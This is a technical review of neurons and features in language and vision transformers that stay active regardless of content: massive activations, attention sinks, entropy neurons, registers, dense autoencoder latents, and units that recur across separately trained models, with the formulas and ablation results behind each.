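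Wang and colleagues instead look for neurons that matter for one particular domain, so their method can skip any neuron that also ranks high on a reference dataset, such as ordinary text. Before this filtering, they compared the top-ranked units for mathematics, code and general text in Qwen3-4B. The intersection over union of the three sets was 0.085 for MLP neurons and 0.264 for attention units, which are single entries in the combined output of the attention heads. For three lists of equal length, this means at most about 22% of each MLP list and 52% of each attention list can be common to all three. Studies that record only MLP neurons may therefore miss many of the units that tasks share.

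## Mechanisms that produce content-independent activity

A unit that stays active on every task may be constant, follow a token's position, or depend on a property of the text that has little to do with its topic, such as how predictable the next word is. The last kind is not content-independent, because predicting its activation requires seeing the text. A search for low between-prompt variance can return all three kinds.

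### Dead and positional neurons

Dead neurons, which never fire, are the trivial case. In the OPT models, Voita and colleagues found them only in the first half of the network. Some may respond only to something very rare. A neuron that fires on one token in a billion would have about a 98% chance of staying silent throughout the 20 million tokens they used.

To find positional neurons, they measured the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron fires. This is the amount that knowing the position reduces uncertainty about firing. If $f_t$ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $t$, and $f$ is its firing frequency over all $T$ positions, then

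$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t\log\frac{f_t}{f}+(1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

A neuron that fires on exactly the first half of every text scores $\log 2\approx 0.69$, and one that fires equally often at every position scores 0. Voita and colleagues used 2,048-token texts from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code, and kept neurons that scored above 0.05.

This cut-off misses neurons that fire on the first token of every text and nowhere else. Token position predicts their firing perfectly, but they score only about 0.004 because there is so little uncertainty about whether they will fire. They matter because similar neurons produce massive activations.

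In the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, Voita and colleagues found ten second-layer neurons that work almost like switches, turning on and off repeatedly as the position increases. Each has a similar pattern shifted along the text, and together they cover every position. The larger models have no such neurons, and their positional neurons follow broader patterns, such as firing only near the beginning. A 125-million-parameter model trained without any explicit information about position still developed positional neurons, though not the repeating kind.

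The strongest positional neurons behave the same way on Wikipedia as on code, so they nearly meet the definition of content-independence. But Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron fired, so the size of its activation might still depend on the text. They also didn't test the effect of removing these neurons.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value in the residual stream as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four such values among about 40,000 in a short text. They appear at two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-13B they appear only on the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

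These values change little from one text to another, relative to their size. The table compares them with a median-sized value in LLaMA2-7B, measured over 100 texts:

| Value in the residual stream | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest massive activation | 2,556.8 | 141.0 | 19,881 | 0.06 |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 | 83.0 | 6,889 | 0.06 |
| Median-sized value | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.5 |

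A ranking by raw variance would put the massive activations last, and a ranking by CV would put them first.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their mean instead left accuracy at 68.94%, as expected if the activations act as a bias.

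Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. They computed one mean for the first token and another for later tokens. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
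| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The massive activations are close to constant in all six models, but only some models depend heavily on them. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which. Some models may depend on them less because later layers restore the values after they are zeroed. In Falcon-2-11B, the largest values grow in several steps at different depths, so zeroing them at the first step may not remove them for long.

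### How a few neurons write the large values

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations appear and disappear. One or two early blocks, usually MLP blocks, add the large values to the residual stream, where they stay through the middle layers because nothing overwrites the stream. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding large values of the opposite sign.

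The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1, and each attention block applies the same matrix to it in every text. These matrices move most tokens in first position toward the direction that triggers massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary in first position, and more than 98% produced massive activations in all seven models they tested. Periods and newlines can end up in a similar state because many early attention heads attend mostly to the token itself.

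Gated neurons can produce large values efficiently because they multiply two terms that both grow with the input. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, identified the neurons responsible in six models. They found that one coordinate of the MLP block's normalized input stands out on the first token. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. In one example, it had a value of 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 on the other four. If $x$ is its value, and $g_k$ and $u_k$ are neuron $k$'s gate and input weights for that coordinate, then for very large $x$

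$$a_k \approx \begin{cases} g_k u_k x^2 & \text{if } g_k > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } g_k < 0\end{cases}$$

Doubling $x$ therefore makes the activation about four times as large. To estimate each neuron's contribution, Mao and colleagues multiplied its coefficient $g_k u_k$ by the length of its output weight vector. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared contributions. In the other five models, two or three neurons dominate. Their output weights are concentrated on the few coordinates where the massive activations appear.

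These neurons are much like the hypothetical neuron that outputs 500 on the first token and 1 everywhere else. They are content-independent to the extent that position determines when they fire strongly. In models where punctuation or words such as "of" also trigger them, predicting their activations requires some knowledge of the text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues assumed that in Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged on these tokens, and they said that details differ in other models. Mao and colleagues dispute this assumption, though they found it roughly true in Llama 2 7B alone. In QwQ-32B, SiLU shrinks the vector of gate values to 12% of its original length. Both papers still explain massive activations by quadratic growth in an early MLP block.

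The evidence that a single input coordinate controls the process is mixed. When Mao and colleagues fed random numbers into the MLP block of LLaMA-3.2-1B, the block produced massive activations if the largest number was at coordinate 894, but not if it was at coordinate 0 or 1742, so a large value at 894 is enough to trigger them. They also overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token of real sentences and measured the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upward, including values typical of ordinary tokens, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Either something else can trigger massive activations when coordinate 894 is small, or the first token can attract attention without them.

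It is also unclear how much depends on neuron 1417. Owen and colleagues raised the WikiText perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-1B from 9.07 to 6,249 by zeroing its massive activations, so removing their only source should severely damage the model. Yet Qin and colleagues found that zeroing any single critical unit in the instruction-tuned version did little harm. Neuron 1417 may not be one of those units, or other neurons may contribute more at realistic input values than the formula for very large $x$ implies. Ablating neuron 1417 alone would help settle the question.

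Large activations can also arise without MLP neurons. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with attention blocks in place of all its MLP blocks, and its largest activation still reached 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design. Without MLP blocks, the large values build up gradually over several layers.

### From large values to attention sinks

Normalization turns tokens with massive activations into almost the same vector. Suppose a residual stream vector has 4,096 coordinates, of which one is 2,500, one is −1,500 and the rest are around 0.2 in size. Dividing by its root mean square, about 46, gives 55 and −33 at the two large coordinates and about 0.004 at the others, so almost everything that distinguished this token from another disappears. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens, so their vectors point in nearly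 the same direction.

Attention heads compute their keys and values from these normalized vectors. Because the key is nearly the same in every text, many heads can learn to give it a high score. This produces an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no other position is relevant, the head can put its attention there.

A sink also adds a nearly constant vector to the output. If a head gives the sink a weight $p$ and the sink's value vector is $v$, the sink contributes $p\,v$. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that this contribution was nearly identical across tokens and similar across texts. A large activation at one position can therefore act like a bias at all later positions. Unlike the bias in an MLP block, this contribution can shrink, because the head can reduce $p$ when other tokens are relevant.

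Some transformers can do without massive activations, even though trained models that have them may depend on them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head to serve as a bias. It performed as well as the original without developing massive activations. Owen and colleagues report that this method doesn't work in every model.

Attention sinks don't need massive activations either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different forms of normalization:

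| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which limits each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The sink ratio, which measures how common attention sinks are, stayed near the standard level or rose in all three modified models, even though their largest activations were far smaller. In another experiment, letting each head scale its output according to the current token nearly eliminated both attention sinks and massive activations, with little effect on perplexity.

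### Outlier coordinates and the optimizer

Some residual stream coordinates, called *outlier features*, are large on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues used an existing definition, which requires a magnitude above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none were coordinates where massive activations occur. A coordinate can qualify by being large on just 7% of tokens, so meeting the definition doesn't show that it is always on. Coordinate 927 in the vision transformer MAE ViT-L is a clearer case, because it was large on every token of the image they examined.

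It is surprising that outliers line up with single coordinates at all. Since rotating the stream's axes need not change the model's outputs, a large value could equally well be spread over thousands of coordinates. One possible explanation is the Adam optimizer, which most developers use to train language models. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient $g$, whichever axes describe it. Adam instead rescales each coordinate separately:

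$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient at coordinate $i$, and $v_i$ is a running average of its square. Suppose the first gradient is $(1, 0)$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, Adam takes a step of length $\eta$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same gradient into $(0.71, 0.71)$, and Adam then moves by $\eta$ along both axes, a step 41% longer. The choice of axes therefore affects training, which could make large values more likely to line up with the axes. The learned weights of the normalization layers also act on each coordinate separately and could have a similar effect.

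This argument explains how coordinates can become special, but not why a few of them become so large. Training experiments in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* show that optimizer settings affect the size of massive activations. Turning off weight decay raised the largest value from 3,818 to 12,275. Changing how quickly old gradients lose weight in $v_i$ gave values from 1,855 to 3,818, with the highest at the middle setting. But all these models used AdamW, a version of Adam, so the experiments don't show whether an optimizer that treats all directions alike would prevent outliers.

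### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons change how confident a model is but mostly leave its preferred next token the same. A search for neurons that recur across GPT-2 models drew attention to them. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues then worked out how they operate (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024).

Entropy neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large output weights, yet they have very little direct effect on next-token scores. This is because the output matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores, maps some directions to almost zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768, and the neurons write almost entirely into them.

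Their effect comes from the final normalization. Let $u$ be the part of the stream that affects the scores and $n$ the part that the output matrix ignores. If the two are at right angles, and leaving out LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean and its learned parameters, the scores are roughly

$$\text{scores} \approx W_U\,u\;\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2+\|n\|^2}}$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and $d$ is the number of coordinates. An entropy neuron can make $n$ longer, which shrinks every score by the same factor. Suppose there are two possible tokens with scores of 4 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 98%. If $n$ grows until the whole vector is twice as long, the scores become 2 and 0 and the probability falls to 88%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction increases.

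Stolfo and colleagues tested whether neurons act through the normalization factor by replacing their activations with their means, once normally and once with that factor held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

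*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered output entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model trained to work without normalization, the same ablation changed neither, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

Stolfo and colleagues showed that the activations of entropy neurons vary, contrary to an earlier suggestion that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. They recorded six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small while the model read 100-token passages, each repeated once. During the repetition, when the next token is easy to predict, the average activation of four of the six changed substantially. One of them, neuron 2378, makes the model less confident. When the researchers kept its activation from rising above its average on the first reading,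 output entropy fell by as much as 70%.

*Induction heads*, the attention heads that detect repetition, contribute to this change. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of them, neuron 2378's activation returned close to its level on the unrepeated text. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) builds on this connection by examining whether entropy neurons help control copying from the prompt.

The activations of entropy neurons depend on whether the text repeats itself, which can happen in a recipe or a legal contract. In that sense the neurons are independent of topic, but they are neither constant nor content-independent. They may still have low between-prompt variance if all the prompts are about equally repetitive.

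The activations of entropy neurons may also help explain changes in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, and concluded that they can't explain the difference in confidence. But that comparison used only the weights, so the same neurons could still fire at different times or more strongly after post-training.

### Token-frequency neurons

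Stolfo and colleagues also discovered neurons that adjust scores according to how common each token is. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move toward the overall frequencies of tokens in its training data. A token-frequency neuron moves them closer to those frequencies or further away. It changes the score of each token $v$ by an amount roughly proportional to

$$\log p_v - \overline{\log p}$$

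where $p_v$ is the token's frequency and the second term is the average log frequency over the vocabulary.

Token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M were identified by replacing neurons' activations with their means and then restoring the part of the token scores that follows token frequency. If restoring it removed much of the ablation's effect, the neuron had been acting through token frequency. Neuron 417 in the last layer, for example, lowers the scores of common tokens. This brings the predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, probably because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

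Stolfo and colleagues do not report the variance of these neurons, but their activations cannot be constant, because mean ablation has an effect. The neurons also help regulate confidence when a passage is repeated. Like entropy neurons, they therefore seem to respond to the text but not to its topic.

### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token. Some of them also have massive activations. In two of the three models that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, these appeared at fixed coordinates, but the patches that carried them varied from image to image. Some developers add extra learned tokens called *registers*, which don't correspond to any part of the image. In the largest model with registers that the team examined, all the massive activations appeared in one register.

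Registers were originally thought to gather information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing every register's vector at every layer with its mean over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, hardly changed in any of four model sizes. It fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. The registers therefore act as constants, at least for this task. A task that requires locating objects might depend more on how they vary.

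*Register neurons* are the MLP neurons that write such large values, so they are the visual counterparts of the neurons that Mao and colleagues identified. In a model without registers, a register neuron would fire on a few patches of most images. Its average activation over an image might be steady, but a patch's position alone would not predict whether the neuron fires there. The experiments with registers concern whole tokens, so they provide only indirect evidence about these neurons.

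### Always-on and dense autoencoder latents

Researchers call the units of a sparse autoencoder *latents*. Most are zero on a given input, and none are negative. The autoencoder approximates the model's internal vector by multiplying each latent by a learned direction and adding up the results, usually with a bias. Since the bias can supply any constant part of the vector, a latent that never changed would be redundant.

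Lyu and colleagues found 10 always-on latents among about 65,000. These latents rank near the top for every image, but their activations fluctuate noticeably. The images that activate them most strongly share general textures or areas of color, so the latents may respond to simple visual content. Setting them to zero barely changed accuracy on questions about which objects are in an image (from 84.63% to 84.68%), while zeroing latents specific to each image lowered it to 63.08%. The model therefore doesn't need the always-on latents' usual level or their variation for this task.

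In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, reflect something in the language model's own activations and are not just a side effect of training the autoencoder. They studied these latents mostly in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the directions the dense latents use from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, it learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of less active latents did not have this effect.

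Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Since a latent's activation can't be negative, an autoencoder needs two latents to represent positive and negative values along one direction. If the model's activation along that direction is positive on 60% of tokens and negative on 40%, one latent will be active on 60% of tokens and the other on 40%. Neither latent is always active, even though the model uses the direction on every token.

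Some dense latents track position, measured from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Paragraph-tracking latents don't respond to line breaks added only for formatting, so they depend on the text's actual structure. Other dense latents lie in directions that the output matrix maps nearly to zero. Removing one such latent from the final layers lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and this effect was much smaller when the normalization factor was held fixed, which matches the mechanism of entropy neurons.

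Other dense latents clearly depend on content. In the final layers, some raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. In the middle layers, some seem to track the current idea, and their meaning changes from text to text. For example, one pair in layer 12 separates facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

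Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested such pairs by strengthening one latent or the other while the model wrote, then asking a second language model which latent's examples the output resembled. For the pair in layer 12, the answer was unclear in 4.3% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71.1% when they came from other texts. The pair could be active on text about any subject, but its activations reflect what the text says. The researchers explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suggest that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

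### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | What the activation depends on | Variance profile | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neuron | Nothing in the recorded text | Zero within and between prompts | None on that text |
| Positional neuron | Position in the text | High within prompts, low between prompts of equal length | Unknown |
| Massive activation, and the neurons that write it | Mainly position, sometimes punctuation or common words | High within prompts, small relative to the mean at a fixed position | Ranges from collapse to almost none when values are zeroed, almost none when set to position-specific means |
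| Outlier coordinate | Unclear | Large on many tokens, but not necessarily steady | Not tested separately |
| Entropy neuron | How repetitive or predictable the text is | Varies within prompts, may be low between similar prompts | Changes confidence more than the choice of token |
| Token-frequency neuron | Probably the model's uncertainty | Not constant, amount not reported | Moves predictions toward or away from token frequencies |
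| Register token | Almost nothing in the image | Low between images | Almost none when set to its mean |
| Register neuron | Which token stores the large value | Probably high within images, possibly low between them | Not tested separately |
| Always-on latent | Possibly texture and color | Fluctuates, but always ranks among the most active | Almost none |
| Dense latent | Position, structure, uncertainty or content, depending on the latent | Active on more than 10% of tokens, but not constant | Depends on the latent |

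## Neurons that recur in independently trained models

Entropy neurons first drew attention in a search for neurons with close counterparts in separately trained models. The same kind of search looks promising for finding neurons that fire regardless of content, because if a model must perform some function on every text, every training run might produce a neuron that performs it. But these searches usually match neurons by correlating their activations, which works badly for neurons whose activations hardly vary.

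### Matching neurons by correlation

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 17 in one model has no special relation to neuron 17 in another. To find counterparts, researchers run both models on the same text and look for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared image classifiers this way, and in 2024 *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* applied the idea to language models. The study used the Pearson correlation between neuron $i$ in one model and neuron $j$ in another:

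$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(a_i-\mu_i)(a_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

The correlation is 1 if the two neurons' deviations from their means are always in the same positive proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it avoids the rescaling problem that affects raw variance.

The researchers ran 100 million tokens of varied text through GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. A high maximum could occur without a true counterpart, because GPT2-medium has 98,304 candidate neurons and the models' layers carry similar information overall. They therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which is approximately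 a rotation. The resulting mixtures carry much the same information as the neurons but no longer line up with individual ones.

The *excess correlation* is the difference between the two maxima, averaged over the set $M$ of other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. In the study, a neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. A neuron with a best match of 0.65 and a baseline of 0.10 passes, while one with a best match of 0.90 and a baseline of 0.45 fails, even though its match is closer. The score is high for neurons whose pattern appears in single neurons in both models rather than across the layer as a whole.

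In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed the 0.5 threshold, or about 1.3% (the study also reports 1.23%). The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. The researchers chose this threshold arbitrarily, and a different one would give different percentages.

### What the recurring neurons respond to

To sort the recurring neurons into families, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit. They scored each test by how much of a neuron's variance it explained. If a fraction $\beta$ of tokens pass the test, the score is

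$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{fail}}+\beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{pass}}}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{pass}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{fail}}$ are the variances within the two groups. A neuron that outputs 10 on every token with a digit and 0 on every other token scores 1.

Most of the families respond to something specific. The most common neurons fire on a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, some neurons fire on the letter itself and, less strongly, on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to grammatical features such as plurals and negation, or to subjects such as medicine and places in Canada.

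The statistics also suggest that recurring neurons are selective. They usually have large weights and a strongly negative input bias compared with other neurons in the same layer. They are inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active, which is nearly the opposite of how a steady neuron behaves.

Recurring neurons can be content-independent. Some depend on position, mostly in the first three layers, and 105 respond to the token that marks the beginning of a text. Correlation can find these neurons because their activations change *within* each text.

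Correlation can also exaggerate how alike two neurons are. Suppose two neurons both output 500 on the first token of every 1,000-token text. On later tokens, both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, but they vary independently. Their correlation is still about 0.996, because the first token accounts for nearly all the variance. Without the first token, the correlation would be zero.

The study also examined neurons' weights to find those with general roles. Some neurons appear to switch attention heads off by making them attend to the beginning-of-text token. In GPT2-medium, the median head's output from that token is 19.4 times shorter than its average output from other tokens, so a head that attends only there adds little to the residual stream. When the researchers removed one fifth-layer neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the first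 token and its output grew. A neuron like this could be useful in text on any subject, but its activation must vary for it to switch a head on and off.

### Larger models and more selective neurons

The name "Rosetta neurons" comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), which found common units in image models with different designs and training tasks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. These families don't all divide text into the same tokens, so to compare two models, the researchers averaged activations over the shortest stretches of text whose boundaries both models share.

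Under the *mutual nearest neighbor* rule, two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron. The rule sets no minimum correlation and allows each neuron only one match. If a model has many near-duplicates, such as the 105 beginning-of-text neurons, most of them may go unmatched. The excess-correlation rule can accept all of them because it lets several neurons share a best match.

The number of recurring neurons, $R$, grew with model size according to a power law, $R = c\,N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the average number of MLP neurons in the two models. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. So when $N$ increases fiftyfold, from 40,000 to 2 million, the number of recurring neurons grows about 7- to 15-fold, and their share of all neurons falls to 14–31% of what it was. The curves fit closely, but each language-model curve has only three to six points, so the evidence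 for an exact power law is weaker than the fit suggests.

The search procedure alone does not explain the matches. Untrained models gave few matches, and the number did not grow consistently. Dravid and colleagues also shuffled the text positions in one model, which keeps each neuron's distribution of activations but breaks its link to the text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

They explain the power law with a model of features competing for neurons. Suppose the importance of the $r$-th most important feature is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Let $s_r$ be the ratio of signal to interference in the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. The network has a limited budget for making features clean, which grows in proportion to $N$, and improving an already clean feature brings diminishing returns. The best allocation is then

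$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1 \quad\text{for } r<r_0$$

and zero for less important features. The cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features clean enough to recur.

For example, if $\beta=2$ and $r_0=100$, the 50th feature has a ratio of 3. Making the network about four times as large raises $r_0$ to 200, which gives the 50th feature a ratio of 15 and the 100th a ratio of 3. Twice as many features therefore reach a ratio of 3, and those that had already reached it become cleaner.

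The model predicts that recurring neurons become more selective as networks grow, which fits the evidence. In three language-model families, the output weights of recurring neurons favored small groups of tokens more strongly in larger models, while those of other neurons showed almost no such preference. Recurring neurons in larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models were also more likely to respond most strongly to code or mathematics.

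Dravid and colleagues used the average activation of one recurring neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from functions in six programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was 0.98 out of 1. A non-recurring neuron from the same layer, chosen by the same rule for its response to JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection.

### When they appear and what removing them does

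Dravid and colleagues also compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. These are the numbers of recurring neurons at several stages of training:

| Model | MLP neurons | Untrained | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps | End (143,000 steps) | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 194 | 491 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,498 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
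| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,226 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,125 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The final share for Pythia-160M is almost seven times the 1.26% found with the excess-correlation rule, probably largely because mutual matching has no minimum correlation. In the two largest models, the count peaked early and then fell by about half. The models may first learn the same simple patterns, such as which words are common, before many of their neurons take on roles that differ between runs.

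*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* followed five GPT-2 Small models over a later period, from 25% to 75% of the way through training. This table gives the average percentage of neurons that counted as universal under three thresholds:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

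The percentages changed little between the last two checkpoints, and more than 80% of the recurring neurons at one checkpoint still qualified at the next. In the last two of the twelve layers, the figure was above 90%. The threshold had a much larger effect than training time. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 removed almost four-fifths of the recurring neurons, which suggests that no clear gap separates them from the rest.

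The same study found that zeroing all the recurring neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. The researchers report that zeroing *all* the other neurons, about 95% of the model's MLP neurons, made little difference. This control is hard to interpret, because Ji and colleagues found that zeroing about 12% of units at random in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced every benchmark score to zero. The control group in the GPT-2 experiment may have been smaller than the description implies.

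Dravid and colleagues used a better control. They ablated 2,672 recurring neurons in Pythia-160M, about 7% of its 36,864 neurons, and compared the result with ablating other neurons from the same layers. Removing the recurring neurons sharply degraded the model. Because the controls came from the same layers, the recurring neurons can't matter only because of which layers they are in, but they may still differ from the controls in other ways, such as having larger weights.

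Neither experiment shows that the recurring neurons are active all the time. Thousands of neurons can be important together even if each responds only to certain words or subjects, because most passages will activate some of them.

### Why correlation misses constant neurons

If a neuron is exactly constant, its standard deviation is zero, and the formula for correlation becomes zero divided by zero. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns "not a number" in this case. Correlation therefore could not match two neurons from different models even if both output exactly 10 on every token.

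A nearly constant neuron does have a correlation, but the value depends entirely on its small deviations:

| Neuron in model A | Neuron in model B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | Always 10 | Undefined |
| 10, with deviations of about 0.1 | 10, with unrelated deviations of about 0.1 | 0 |
| 10, with deviations of about 0.1 | −3, with the same deviations | 1 |
| 10 on commas, otherwise 0 | 2 on commas, otherwise 0 | 1 |

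In the second row, the neurons have almost the same activation on every token, but their correlation indicates no relationship. In the third, they have opposite signs but match perfectly.

A formula that Dravid and colleagues derive shows when deviations will match. If $s$ and $s'$ are the signal-to-interference ratios of a shared feature in the two neurons, then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

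The correlation is 0.9 when both ratios are 9, but only 0.09 when both are 0.1. The neurons' means don't appear in the formula because the derivation subtracts them at the start. A steady neuron's deviations may come mostly from weak, unrelated influences that differ between models, so its ratios will often be low. Measuring on more text won't raise the correlation, because these differences are real properties of the two models.

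Rounding can hide small variations in a neuron's activation. Models often run in bfloat16, a number format that can represent 10 and 10.0625 but nothing in between. If an activation varies by only 0.01 around 10, the recording may show a constant.

This may help explain another result from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Nearly all of the most frequently active neurons have small excess correlations, so they don't count as universal. They are mostly in the first quarter of the network, and their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which suggests they partly cancel what they detect.

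These frequently active neurons may differ from model to model, or the group may recur even though its individual neurons do not. GELU returns nearly its input when that input is large and positive. If a group of neurons always stays in this range, each activation is nearly a linear function of the block's input, and another training run could compute the same thing with different mixtures of these neurons. Multiplying the group's activations by an invertible matrix and its output weights by the inverse leaves the group's output nearly unchanged, as long as the biases keep every neuron in that range.

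*Convergent Learning* suggests a related explanation for why some units in one image classifier have no match in another. One network might use six units to represent the variety of human faces, while another uses five.

### How to test whether a constant unit recurs

Testing whether a constant neuron has a counterpart in another model requires measurements that don't depend on how its activation varies. One is the size of its average contribution, $|\mu_k|\,\|w_{\text{out},k}\|$, relative to the norm of the residual stream. The neuron and its counterpart should make similarly large contributions and vary little on diverse text. This is only a first filter, since unrelated neurons can easily have similar averages.

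The average contributions should also point in corresponding directions. Researchers can't compare these vectors directly, because each model has its own residual stream axes. If the models have the same vocabulary, researchers can multiply each vector by its model's output matrix and compare the effects on every token's score. This works best in late layers, but it would miss entropy neurons, which write mostly in directions that the output matrix ignores. For neurons that this method doesn't suit, researchers could record both residual streams on the same text, fit a linear map from one to the other, and use it to compare the directions.

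Ablation is a more informative test. Researchers could zero the candidate neuron in each model, record how the probability of the correct next token changes at every position, and correlate the two sets of changes. This can work even when correlating activations fails, because removing a constant activation can affect some predictions much more than others. Mean ablation would not work here, because it leaves an exactly constant neuron unchanged. The effects of ablating the two candidates should correlate much more strongly with each other than with the effects of ablating other neurons in the same layers that have equally large average contributions.

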